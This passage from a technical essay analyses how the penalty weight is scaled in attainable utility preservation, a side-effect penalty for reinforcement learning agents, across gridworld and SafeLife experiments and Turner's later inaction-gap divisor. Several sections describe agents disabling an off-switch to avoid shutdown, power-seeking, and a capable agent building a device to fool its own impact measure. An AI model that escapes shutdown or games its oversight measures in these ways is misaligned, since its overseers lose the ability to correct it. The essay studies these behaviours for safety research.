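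The divisor helps here. With fewer goals the raw penalty shrinks, but SCALE shrinks with it, so λ can stay the same.

The sweep over γ was less smooth. At low values, the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving. If a goal gives its reward in one square, each step away from that square multiplies the goal's value by γ, a loss of 0.4% at γ = 0.996 but 10% at γ = 0.9. Dividing by SCALE doesn't remove this effect, because the loss is already a proportion. Performance in Options was best near γ = 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary values then took more experience to learn.

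One λ worked for all five levels. Krakovna and colleagues tuned their weight separately for each penalty in each environment. They chose among eight values from 0.1 to 300, based on a performance score that the agent didn't see. They weren't looking for a common weight, so their weights might still have transferred between environments.

The five levels are also an easy test of transfer. An agent that can reach the best of 20 states and stay there has an average attainable value of about 238 per random goal, compared with about 248 for 100 states. For 30 goals, SCALE would be roughly 7,100 in the smaller level and 7,400 in the larger one, so dividing by a fixed number in that range would have given λ nearly the same meaning in both. A harder test would use levels whose attainable totals differ by a factor of ten or more.

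### Why reaching the goal pays 1 − λ

The threshold at λ = 1 follows from the way most of the levels end. Once the agent reaches the goal, the episode is over, and it can no longer collect any auxiliary reward. All its auxiliary values drop to 0. The raw penalty for the final action g is therefore

penalty(s,g) = Σᵢ |0 − Qᵢ(s,∅)| = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅) = SCALE(s).

The scaled penalty is exactly 1, whatever the auxiliary rewards are and however many there are. Since the goal itself is worth 1, the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching it. If λ is above 1, that is a loss, and doing nothing, which always has a penalty of 0, is better. (The agent may collect one more step of auxiliary reward as it reaches the goal. If each goal is worth about 200, this lowers the scaled penalty by half a percent at most.)

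A λ below 1 doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish, because it also incurs penalties on the way. If P is the total scaled penalty before the final action, the whole route scores about 1 − λ(1 + P), ignoring discounting. The agent sets out only if

λ < 1 / (1 + P).

At λ = 0.67, P must stay below about 0.49. The upper limit of 1 is the same in every level, but the value at which the agent stops working depends on the route.

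The result also depends on the goal being worth 1 and on the episode ending when the agent reaches it. If the goal were worth 50, as in the environments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent would receive 50 − λ, and the limit would be 50. The vase robot's episode continues after it reaches B, and the robot can still return to its charger, so it took the detour for any λ up to 18.

Ending the episode at B would also keep the penalty from reflecting the damage to the vase. The direct route breaks the vase on the same step that ends the episode. That step's scaled penalty is 1 whether or not the vase breaks, because ending the episode removes all attainable auxiliary reward, so the direct route scores 1 − λ. The detour has a scaled penalty of 0.05 on its first step and 1 on its second. With the usual discount of 0.9 on the second step, it scores 0.9 − 0.95λ. The direct route is better for every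 λ below 1, and above 1 the robot stands still, so no value of λ makes it take the detour. This problem doesn't arise with the crate in Options, because the agent pushes the crate before the final step and incurs a separate penalty.

### Multiplying and shifting the rewards

Overman and Bayati note that the divisor is there because a designer can multiply an auxiliary reward by a positive number c or add a constant b without changing the goal. Dividing by SCALE cancels c but not b.

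The proof takes a few lines. If Rᵢ becomes cRᵢ + b, every later reward is c times as large, plus b. The constants add up to b(1 + γ + γ² + …), so the new value is

Qᵢ′(s,a) = cQᵢ(s,a) + b/(1−γ).

The last term is the same for acting and for waiting. It disappears from the difference, and the raw penalty becomes exactly c times the old one. If the divisor is itself a penalty, such as that for making a paperclip, it also becomes c times as large, and the scaled penalty doesn't change. Turner and colleagues prove the full invariance for a divisor of that kind. SCALE, however, is a sum of values and not of differences. For n auxiliary rewards it becomes

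SCALE′(s) = c × SCALE(s) + nb/(1−γ).

The factor c cancels as before if b = 0, but if b is positive, the divisor grows faster than the penalty. For example, at γ = 0.996, adding 1 to each reward adds 250 to each value. A goal worth 200 is then worth 450, so a loss of 5 points falls from 2.5% of the total to 1.1%.

Adding a negative constant can cause worse problems. Subtracting 0.8 from each reward lowers a value of 200 to 0, so the penalty is divided by zero. Subtracting 0.9 lowers the value to −25, and dividing by a negative number turns the penalty into a bonus for having an impact.

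Episodes that end add a further problem, because the agent collects no b after the end. Suppose reaching the goal lowers a value from 200 to 0, or from 450 to 0 after the designer adds 1 to every reward. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal is 1 in both cases, but the penalty for the 5-point loss falls by more than half. A designer who checked only that the agent stops working at λ = 1 would not notice the change. A larger λ could not undo it, because restoring the old penalty for the 5-point loss would take a λ of 0.67 × 2.25, or about 1.5, at which the agent would no longer pursue the goal.

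This also limits the proof when the divisor is a penalty. The raw penalty for ending the episode rises from 200 to 450, while the penalty for a reference action that doesn't end the episode stays the same. The invariance holds if the agent keeps receiving b after the episode ends, as the term b/(1−γ) assumes.

The primary reward is simpler. If R becomes cR + b and the designer multiplies λ by c, the penalized reward becomes

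cR + b − cλ × penalty/SCALE = c(R − λ × penalty/SCALE) + b.

This is the old penalized reward multiplied by c, plus a constant, so the same behaviour remains optimal. Here too, b is harmless only if it doesn't depend on when the episode ends. A bonus for every step would reward the agent for delaying the goal.

### One shared divisor or one for each goal

SCALE adds up all the goals before dividing. A designer could also divide the change in each goal by that goal's own value and then average the results, which is how Turner later described AUP with several auxiliary goals:

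(1/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Qᵢ(s,∅).

Both formulas average the same relative changes, but the shared divisor weights each goal by its share of the total value, while the goal-by-goal version weights all goals equally. If one goal is worth 200 and the other 2, the shared divisor gives the first about 99% of the weight instead of half.

| Effect of the action | Shared divisor | Goal by goal, then averaged |
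|---|---|---|
| Lowers the large goal from 200 to 100 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Lowers the small goal from 2 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Raises the small goal from 2 to 20 | 0.089 | 4.5 |
| Ends the episode | 1 | 1 |

Under the shared divisor, the agent can ruin the small goal and incur almost no penalty, even if that goal is worth little only because the designer happened to write its rewards in different units. Giving each goal its own divisor cancels a separate factor c for each goal, which SCALE can't do. It also keeps the 1 − λ result, because every goal loses 100% of its value when the episode ends.

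Dividing each goal's change by that goal's own value makes the penalty unstable for goals that are nearly out of reach. If waiting leaves a goal with a value of 0.01, an action that raises it to 1 has a relative change of 99, which can dominate the average. With the shared divisor, the same change adds little to the penalty as long as another goal keeps the total high.

Turner and colleagues' experiments can't show which version is better. With rewards drawn from the same range and about 20 reachable states, most attainable values should lie within about 10% of each other, so the two formulas would give similar penalties. The choice would matter for the application they propose. In it, designers train an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and use what it has learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. If a widget earned 100 points and an intact vase earned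 1, the shared divisor would mostly protect the widgets.

Under both formulas, goals that an action doesn't affect weaken its penalty. The normalized penalty for losing the vase is 0.5 when the robot has two auxiliary goals of equal value. With 28 more goals of the same value, none of which involve the vase, it would fall to 1/30, or about 0.03, although the raw penalty would still be 10. A designer who adds unrelated goals as a precaution therefore has to raise λ to keep the vase as safe as it was. The penalty weakens in a similar way when the agent becomes more capable and its attainable values grow.

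Standardizing each auxiliary reward before training would fix some of this. The designer could subtract a reward function's lowest value and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest values, so that every reward runs from 0 to 1. This removes any separate c or b, and the widget goal no longer outweighs the vase goal merely because of its units. Turner and colleagues didn't need this step because they drew all their rewards from the same range. Nayebi bounds the auxiliary utilities but doesn't standardize them in this way.

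Standardized rewards can still have very different attainable values. At γ = 0.996, a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step has an attainable value of 250, while one that gives 1 at every hundredth step has a value of about 3. The lowest reward is also now 0, so SCALE is 0 in a state where no auxiliary reward is attainable. The designer could set the lowest reward slightly above 0, but choosing how far above means choosing b again. Subtracting the mean, the usual statistical method, is unsuitable because it produces negative rewards and could make the divisor negative.

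### When the agent is still learning the divisor

The agent learns the auxiliary values while it learns how to act, so both the penalty and the divisor change during training, and the penalized reward changes with them. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalized reward still converges if the divisor converges to a positive number in every state and the agent keeps exploring.

Their proof shows how sensitive the result is to a small divisor. Let C be the smallest true divisor in any state, and let B be the largest sum of a true divisor and a true penalty. If the estimates of the penalty and the divisor are each within ε of the truth, and ε is smaller than C, the error in the penalized reward is at most

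λ × (B/C) × ε/(C − ε).

Suppose B is 12,000 and ε is 60. If the smallest divisor is 6,000, the error is at most about 0.02λ. If one state has a divisor of 600, the bound rises to about 2.2λ, which could outweigh the whole reward for reaching the goal, and with a divisor of 120 it reaches 100λ. These are worst cases, but they show that a positive divisor may still be too small. For small errors, the bound grows with the inverse square of C.

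Such states occur even in the simple levels. In Correction, if the agent has left the switch alone and waits one more step, the episode ends. The attainable values for waiting then include at most one last step of reward, which totals about 15 points across 30 goals, compared with several thousand one step earlier. An estimation error that was harmless then can now be several times as large as the divisor.

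Underestimating the value of waiting distorts the scaled penalty twice, because that value appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose waiting and moving are each truly worth 200 for the only auxiliary goal, so the correct penalty is 0. If the agent has learned the value of moving but puts the value of waiting at 2, the scaled penalty is 198/2 = 99. If it instead puts the value of waiting at 400, the penalty is only 200/400 = 0.5. Underestimates therefore make an undertrained agent too cautious in states where it has seldom tried waiting. The 4,000 episodes of random action reduce the problem, since the agent tries waiting as often as any other action and the penalty doesn't yet affect what it does.

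In a small enough world, the designer can compute the auxiliary values exactly instead of learning them, so no estimation error enters the penalty or a divisor built from those values. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) returned to Options and Damage and computed the values with policy iteration, which evaluates a rule for acting, improves it, and repeats until no further improvement is possible. Policy iteration needs a complete model of the level and must evaluate every state, which is feasible in a gridworld but not in an environment with millions of states.

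## Leaving the divisor out: the SafeLife experiments

AUP's first test in a complex environment used no divisor at all. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved the method from small gridworlds to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. They averaged the raw penalty over n auxiliary rewards and subtracted it directly:

R(s,a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|.

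The average keeps the penalty from growing with the number of goals, but λ still has to make up for the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

### Green cells in place of vases

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life. A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and all other cells stay as they are. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) adds an agent that walks around the grid and creates or removes living cells next to it. The agent earns three points for each new cell in a blue goal area, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit.

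Green cells don't affect the reward, but a small disturbance to their patterns can spread for many steps. The side-effect score, which the agent never sees, measures how much work it would take to rearrange the green cells at the end of an episode into the pattern that would have developed without the agent. An agent that leaves the green cells alone scores 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

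Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. They found λ = 1 a good compromise, while agents with larger penalties tended to do nothing. This λ is easy to interpret without a divisor because the penalty counts cells. At λ = 1, the penalty for changing one cell equals the reward for removing one red cell. But the penalty works badly in levels with spawners, which create new cells at random, because the agent loses points for changes it didn't cause.

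### A single number as the auxiliary reward

The gridworld paper, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), had predicted that AUP would scale "relatively smoothly", since it needs only learned action values. But the gridworld agents had a separate random reward for every state, and SafeLife has billions of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli needed an auxiliary reward that a neural network could learn, so they divided the training into three stages:

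1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, learns to reduce each screen to one number. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward.
2. Over the next million steps, a second network learns the action values for this reward.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, a new agent learns from the penalized reward. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more probable when it turns out better than expected and less probable when it turns out worse.

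During the third stage, λ rises in a straight line from 0.001 to 0.1. After t million steps of that stage,

λ(t) = 0.001 + 0.099 × t/3.9,

so it is about 0.05 halfway through. Wainwright and Eckersley had already raised their penalty gradually. Turner and colleagues explain that the agent first learns the task and then has time to find ways of earning the same reward with fewer side effects. If the penalty is too heavy too soon, the agent escapes it by doing nothing.

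### What the appendix reveals about scale

The appendix lists no step that normalizes the rewards or the auxiliary values. It does list a cap on the size of each training update, but this cap doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty. The pseudocode adds the penalized reward to the game's own reward, even though the penalized reward already includes the game's reward. Read literally, this would count the task reward twice, which would have the same effect as halving λ, but it is more likely to be loose notation.

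The list of settings also shows that λ depended on the auxiliary reward. In one variant, Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, which multiplies each pixel of a shrunken screen by a random weight and sums the results. They set λ to 0.001 for this variant, a hundredth of its final value in the main version. They give no reason, but a sum over many pixels is probably much larger than the autoencoder's output, and a larger auxiliary reward requires a smaller λ.

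Dividing by SCALE(s), as in the gridworlds, would not have been safe in SafeLife, because nothing in the design keeps the autoencoder's output above zero. The axis of the appendix's auxiliary reward chart extends to −0.4. Dividing by the penalty for a reference action, such as one step to the side, would have avoided this problem, though that penalty could come close to zero.

### A perfect score for standing still

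Turner and colleagues varied the final λ on append-still-easy, where the agent builds cells in blue areas and nothing else in the level changes by itself. The last column of the table gives the side-effect score divided by the reward.

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Reward | Side effects per 10 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.82 |
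| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | none earned |

Going from no penalty to λ = 0.1 halves the side effects and leaves the reward almost unchanged. Above 0.1, the reward falls faster than the side effects, so the agent does more damage for each point it earns. At λ = 0.5 and 1, it has fewer side effects mainly because it does less. At λ = 5, it has a perfect side-effect score because it has stopped moving.

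Turner and colleagues prove a bound that helps to explain the freezing. Suppose the auxiliary reward always lay between 0 and 1. If the agent could move between two states in one step in either direction, their attainable utilities would differ by at most 1. A permanent change could shift attainable utility by up to 1/(1−γ), or about 33 at their γ of 0.97. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for an easily reversed step would then be at most 0.1 points, while the penalty for permanent damage could reach about 3.3, slightly more than the agent earns for a new cell in a blue area. With λ = 5, the penalty for an ordinary step could reach 5 points. These figures are illustrative, since the autoencoder's number doesn't have to stay between 0 and 1.

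The sweep leaves a wide gap between λ = 0.1, which works, and λ = 0.5, at which the agent loses three-fifths of its reward, so it doesn't show how precisely a designer has to choose λ.

Averaging the penalty didn't even let the designer add auxiliary rewards without choosing λ again, as it should have. With λ still at 0.1, the task reward was 30.9 with one auxiliary reward, 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. Adding rewards also had a different effect from raising λ. With four auxiliary rewards, the side-effect score was 3.77, far above the 0.99 of the agent with λ = 0.5, which earned slightly more task reward. Poorly learned auxiliary values could produce this pattern, because a noisy penalty would discourage both useful and harmful actions. Turner and colleagues were surprised by the result and did not explain it.

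The penalty became less effective as the number of training levels grew. With eight levels, the penalized agent had 52% of the unpenalized agent's side effects. The share rose to 65% with 16 levels, 73% with 32 and 78% when every episode took place in a new level. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single number can't adequately describe so many levels.

These figures come from the published version of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). According to the NeurIPS reviews, the submitted version had a stranger pattern, in which the smallest λ gave almost no side effects and a larger one gave more. One reviewer found this suspicious and asked for a check. Another was enthusiastic about the work but regarded it as a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation.

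### Three tasks without further tuning

Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on append-still-easy and then used them on three other tasks. Append-still has more green cells, append-spawn adds random spawners, and in prune-still-easy the agent removes red cells instead of building new cells.

| Task | Side effects, relative to the unpenalized agent | Reward, relative to the unpenalized agent |
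|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy (tuned) | 27.8% | higher |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% |
| append-still | 63% | lower |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |

The same final λ reduced side effects on all four tasks, which is evidence of transfer within SafeLife. The agent also coped with spawners, whereas an agent with the cell-counting penalty usually got no reward in append-spawn. However, training differed between tasks. All agents trained for an extra million steps on append-still, and they practised on append-still-easy before starting append-spawn. Turner and colleagues also evaluated every agent on the levels it had trained on.

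The balance between caution and performance varied considerably between tasks. On append-still, the penalized agent earned less and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for the unpenalized one, so a smaller λ might have served it better. On prune-still-easy, it kept its reward but avoided only a quarter of the side effects, so there may have been room for a larger λ. The size of the task reward doesn't explain the difference. SafeLife gives one point for removing a red cell and three for building in a blue area, so λ = 0.1 is larger relative to the reward for each success in prune-still-easy, but the agent was least careful there.

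Results also varied between sets of levels. For append-still-easy, the same settings gave 27.8% of the unpenalized agent's side effects in the main comparison but 52% in the sweep, which used three sets of levels instead of four. Turner reports a lot of variance between the sets in his post about the paper, also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. He lists the gap between append-spawn and the seemingly easier prune-still-easy as an open question.

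Each training run produced its own autoencoder, so λ = 0.1 worked despite small changes in the auxiliary reward. But all these autoencoders had the same design and were trained the same way, so the experiments don't show that 0.1 would work with a different kind of encoder or with auxiliary rewards ten times as large. The λ of 0.001 for the random projection suggests that it wouldn't. The experiments also don't show whether a divisor would have made the results on the four tasks more alike, because Turner and colleagues didn't test one.

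### Why 0.67 and 0.1 are not on the same scale

The gridworld λ of 0.67 multiplies a share of SCALE, while the SafeLife λ of 0.1 multiplies a change in the autoencoder's own units, so the larger λ doesn't necessarily mean a heavier penalty.

If V is the average attainable value of an auxiliary goal, SCALE equals nV, and the gridworld penalty becomes

λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / (nV) = (λ/V) × average change.

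A gridworld agent that can reach about 20 states has a V of about 238, so its λ of 0.67 would be equivalent to about 0.003 in the SafeLife formula. The SafeLife λ of 0.1 would be equivalent to 0.1V in the gridworld formula, which is 0.1 if V is 1 and 3 if V is 30. Turner and colleagues don't report V for the autoencoder's reward.

The task rewards also differ. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal in a gridworld, while an unpenalized SafeLife agent earned about 31 per episode. The gridworld limit of λ = 1, above which the agent did not finish, also depended on the divisor. Without the divisor, the penalty for ending an episode is λV for a typical goal, so no single value of λ is the limit.

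### Later uses of the undivided penalty

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* uses the undivided penalty again, this time in gridworlds. It averages the penalty over 20 auxiliary rewards and sets λ = 0.01, but it also multiplies the task reward by 1−γ, so this λ isn't directly comparable with the other two either. *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a project by a programmer who goes by udeepam, adapts the SafeLife method to Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. Its description gives commands for training an agent on one of the games, but no value for λ and no results.

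Choosing λ remained a recognized problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists three choices that are difficult in practice: the baseline, the measure of change, and the strength of the penalty. In their 2026 description of AUP, Overman and Bayati restore the divisor and keep λ fixed within each implementation.

### λ as a weight on a training signal

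Turner later added a warning to the top of his SafeLife post, which had treated reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He now considers that a serious misconception. He writes that in many cases reward works more like a learning rate for each piece of experience, determining how strongly that experience changes the network. The trained agent need not have reward as its goal.

PPO shows what he means. After an action, training changes the action's probability roughly in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. With the AUP penalty, the advantage has two parts:

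A(s,a) = A_task(s,a) − λ × A_penalty(s,a).

λ therefore sets how strongly the penalty pushes against the task during training. Once training ends, the network chooses actions without calculating the penalty or consulting the auxiliary values. Changing λ at that point has no effect unless training resumes. In an unfamiliar level, the agent relies on habits it acquired elsewhere, and these may not match what the penalty would recommend there. The hard limit on impact from the 2018 proposal doesn't carry over, because it assumes an agent that compares penalized scores before it acts.

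This view also explains the gradual increase in λ. An agent that meets a heavy penalty too early can settle into doing nothing, so the same final λ can produce different behaviour after a different schedule. Only the final λ would matter if training reliably produced the best possible agent for the final penalized reward. A designer who wants to reproduce the SafeLife results needs the starting value and the rate of increase as well as the final value of 0.1.

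It could also explain how a penalty improved performance on append-spawn, where the agent earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward. A penalty can't raise the highest reward possible in a level, but trained agents usually fall short of that maximum. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided learning in a useful direction, even though the auxiliary reward had nothing to do with the task.

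How far the warning applies depends on the learning method. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans by comparing penalized rewards applies λ to each decision. The planning agent in the gridworlds worked this way, so its λ set the trade-off between reward and impact more literally than the SafeLife agents' λ did.

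## Dividing by the agent's own attainable reward

In 2020, Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary rewards for agents far more capable than those in his experiments. Such an agent would measure its impact by how much better it became at earning its own primary reward, R. The divisor would also come from R, so the designer would need neither a paperclip device nor a set of other goals. Turner made four changes to the 2019 formula to reach this proposal, one of which replaced the divisor.

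He assumed an agent that can work out the best plan for any goal instantly and that maximizes the penalized reward.

### From a survival gauge to the primary reward

With a single auxiliary goal, the 2019 formula is

R(s,a) − λ × |Q_aux(s,a) − Q_aux(s,∅)| / Q_aux(s,∅).

Suppose the auxiliary goal is survival, with 1 point for every step the agent stays switched on. Turner thought the number of points the agent could earn was a good measure of its power, because gathering resources or escaping shutdown usually raises that number. But a very capable agent could build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing survival and then limits it to the points it could originally have expected. The measured value would then stay the same however much power the agent gained for its real task.

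Turner's remedy was to make R the auxiliary reward too:

R(s,a) − λ × |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅).

An agent can't become better at earning R without raising its attainable value for R. The argument rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power. Since an agent seeks power for the sake of its own goal, penalizing it for becoming better able to pursue that goal should remove that reason. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

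The formula had an obvious flaw, since it penalized an agent just for collecting reward. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 stands at a machine that gives 1 point per press. It can also spend one step upgrading the machine, which gives no points but doubles the points from every later press. After the upgrade, the agent can attain 20 points. Before the upgrade, its best plan is to upgrade immediately, which is worth 18 points. Waiting a step first lowers this to 16.2, while pressing the button once first gives 1 + 16.2 = 17.2. The press therefore has a scaled penalty of 1/16.2, or about 0.06, although it leaves the agent no more able to earn points than before.

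The cause is that Q* includes the reward for the current step, so the agent incurs a penalty for any reward beyond what waiting would bring. Turner therefore compared only what the agent could attain afterwards:

R(s,a) − λ × |E[V*(s_a)] − E[V*(s_∅)]| / Q*(s,∅).

Here s_a is the next state if the agent acts and s_∅ the next state if it waits. Pressing the button now has no penalty, because the agent can attain 18 points afterwards in either case. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this change is safe only if grabbing as much reward as possible in a single step is safe, since the formula no longer discourages that.

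### Why Turner replaced the first divisor

Turner objected to dividing by Q*(s,∅) mainly because it grows as the agent gains power, which weakens the penalty. An action that adds 5 points to what the agent can attain has a scaled penalty of about 0.5 if waiting would leave it with 10 points, but 0.005 if waiting would leave it with 1,000. An agent that gained power in many small, equal steps would receive a smaller penalty for each step than for the one before.

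He also doubted that equal gains in attainable reward reflect equal gains in power. He thought that, on a scale where 1 is the most an agent could ever attain, going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes far more power than going from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent might reach 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from there to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. The first divisor reverses this order. If waiting leaves the agent where it is, the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 has a scaled penalty of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, while the rise from 0.9 to 0.99 has a scaled penalty of only 0.09/0.9 = 0.1.

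Whether Turner's intuition holds depends on how the agent's chance of getting its reward grows with its resources. Suppose each unit of resources allows one independent attempt with a 50% chance of success. One attempt gives a 0.5 chance, while 0.9 takes about 3.3 attempts and 0.99 about 6.6. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 then takes 3.3 further attempts, which is more than the 2.3 needed to go from 0.5 to 0.9, but not far more. If the chance of failure instead halves each time resources double, and 1 unit gives a 0.5 chance, the agent needs 5 units for 0.9 and 50 for 0.99. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 then takes 4 further units and going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 45, much as Turner supposed.

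Simple distance gives the opposite result. With γ = 0.99, a point of reward is worth 0.5 from 69 steps away, 0.9 from about 10 steps away and 0.99 from one step away. The agent must walk about 58 steps to raise the value from 0.5 to 0.9, but only 9 or 10 to raise it from 0.9 to 0.99. Neither walk gives the agent power in the ordinary sense. Attainable reward rises when an agent gains resources, but also when it merely gets closer to finishing.

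Discussions of "boxing", or confining an AI to a sealed computer, also led Turner to expect small changes at the top of the scale. They had convinced him that boxing barely lowers what a superintelligent system could attain. Short of shutdown, the system's attainable reward might hardly ever change, and he wanted a penalty that still made sense for tiny changes.

### The inaction gap

The replacement divisor is the difference between the value of acting optimally now and the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally:

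R(s,a) − λ × |E[V*(s_a)] − E[V*(s_∅)]| / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅)).

This inaction gap is the value the agent loses by waiting one step. For the agent at the machine, it is 18 − 16.2 = 1.8. The upgrade raises the value of the next state from 18 to 20, so its scaled penalty is 2/1.8, or about 1.11, compared with 0.12 under the old divisor.

The last change was to penalize only increases:

R(s,a) − λ × max(E[V*(s_a)] − E[V*(s_∅)], 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅)).

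Turner had two reasons. A cautious plan often lowers the agent's own attainable reward, and the penalty shouldn't discourage caution. An agent also has to be able to collect a reward that is available only once. The absolute value penalizes the vase robot for doing this. When the robot takes the direct route to B, it collects its only point and can attain nothing more, whereas waiting would have left it with 1 point still to earn. The absolute change is 1, and dividing it by the inaction gap of 0.1 gives a scaled penalty of 10 for finishing the task.

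| Version of the penalty | Press the button | Upgrade the machine | Reach B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward, divided by Q*(s,∅) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Immediate reward removed | 0 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Divided by the inaction gap | 0 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Only increases count | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |

In this example, the final version does what Turner wanted. It penalizes only the upgrade, which makes the agent more able to earn reward later.

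The inaction gap in effect makes the best available action the reference action. A constant added to every reward therefore cancels, as it does with the paperclip, provided the agent keeps receiving the constant. It did not cancel when the divisor was the total attainable reward. λ still has to grow with the scale of the task reward.

Turner said that all the changes except the divisor followed from the idea of penalizing power. He chose the divisor by asking which rescaling would make sense in very different situations without letting the agent shrink the penalty at will. One reader distrusted this method and wanted explicit conditions that would rule out the alternatives.

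### Every best step costs the same

A short derivation shows what the new divisor does. Let a* be the best action in a state, and let D be the increase in attainable reward it brings compared with waiting:

D = E[V*(s_a*)] − E[V*(s_∅)].

By the definition of the two values, the inaction gap is

V*(s) − Q*(s,∅) = R(s,a*) − R(s,∅) + γD.

If neither action pays anything immediately, the gap is simply γD, and the scaled penalty is

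D / (γD) = 1/γ.

The penalty for the best available action no longer depends on the size of the gain. An action that adds a thousandth of a point has the same penalty as one that adds a thousand points. With discounting, this penalty is exactly λ/γ, which is 1.004λ at γ = 0.996. Turner described the penalty as generally no larger than λ.

This keeps the penalty from vanishing for small changes, as he intended. But it doesn't match his intuition about power, because the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and the rise from 0.9 to 0.99 get the same penalty. Other actions that give no immediate reward are penalized in proportion to how much of the gap in value between waiting and the best action they close. An action that closes half the gap has a scaled penalty of 1/(2γ).

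Actions that lose reward at first can have a much larger penalty. Suppose the best action loses 1 point now and brings later reward worth 1.1 points today, so the gap is only 0.1. With γ = 0.9, attainable reward increases by 1.1/0.9, or 1.22, so the scaled penalty is 1.22/0.1, or about 12. An action that is barely worth taking therefore has about eleven times the penalty of an ordinary step towards a goal.

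### A task of k steps

Most tasks take more than one step, and the penalties add up. Suppose a task pays 1 point on its last step and nothing before, and the agent must first take k steps that bring it closer. Each of these advancing steps is the best action at the time and costs λ/γ. The last step has no penalty, because collecting the point leaves less to attain. Ignoring discounting, the whole task scores

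1 − kλ,

so the agent attempts it only if λ is below 1/k.

With discounting, the score is γᵏ − (λ/γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹), which is positive when

λ < γᵏ⁺¹(1 − γ) / (1 − γᵏ).

Turner didn't publish this calculation, but it follows directly from his formula.

| Advancing steps, k | 1/k | Largest λ at γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
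| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00007 |

For long tasks, the limit falls faster than 1/k, because the agent incurs many of the penalties early and receives the reward late.

Turner tested the final formula in only one experiment, on Correction, the gridworld level in which the agent must disable an off-switch to reach its goal. The 2019 agent disabled the switch for any λ up to 1, but with the inaction gap as the divisor, the agent did so only for λ up to 0.125. Turner noted that the penalty now came from following the best route before finishing the level, rather than from finishing it.

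The figure of 0.125, or 1/8, lies between the limits for seven and eight advancing steps at the default γ of 0.996. These correspond to routes of eight and nine moves. Neither Turner's report of the result nor the original paper gives the length of the route, but other details fit a route of about that length. The level has only about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner's post on the earlier gridworld results. Several of Turner and colleagues' agents disabled the switch even though they could plan only nine steps ahead, which suggests that the goal lay within nine moves.

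The match is less precise than it looks. Turner doesn't list the values of λ he tried. If he halved λ each time, the next value above 0.125 was 0.25, and any route with four to seven advancing steps would have given the same result. This supports the idea that penalties add up along the route, but it doesn't confirm the exact formula.

Dividing by the inaction gap also changes the penalty for disabling the switch. The 2019 agent incurred almost no penalty for doing so, since it could still disable the switch after waiting one step. Acting immediately increased its attainable reward by only 0.004, but dividing that increase by the gap gives a full penalty of λ/γ. At the last chance to disable the switch, waiting would mean shutdown, so the increase is almost 1. The gap grows in the same proportion, so the penalty is again λ/γ.

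Escaping shutdown thus has the same penalty as any other step along the corridor. Above λ = 0.125, the agent accepts shutdown because the total penalty for the trip outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. It would also stay put in an equally long level without an off-switch. If the goal were only three advancing steps away, it would disable the switch for any λ up to about 0.33.

λ now depends on the length of the task, and so on how the designer divides time into steps. Suppose a robot needs ten seconds to cross a room. If it makes one decision per second, the crossing takes about ten steps, and λ must stay below about 0.1. If it makes a hundred decisions per second, λ must stay below about 0.001, even if the designer adjusts γ so that a second of delay counts the same. Moving more slowly doesn't help the robot. At a tenth of its top speed, it closes about a tenth of the gap with each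 step, but it needs ten times as many steps.

### When waiting costs almost nothing

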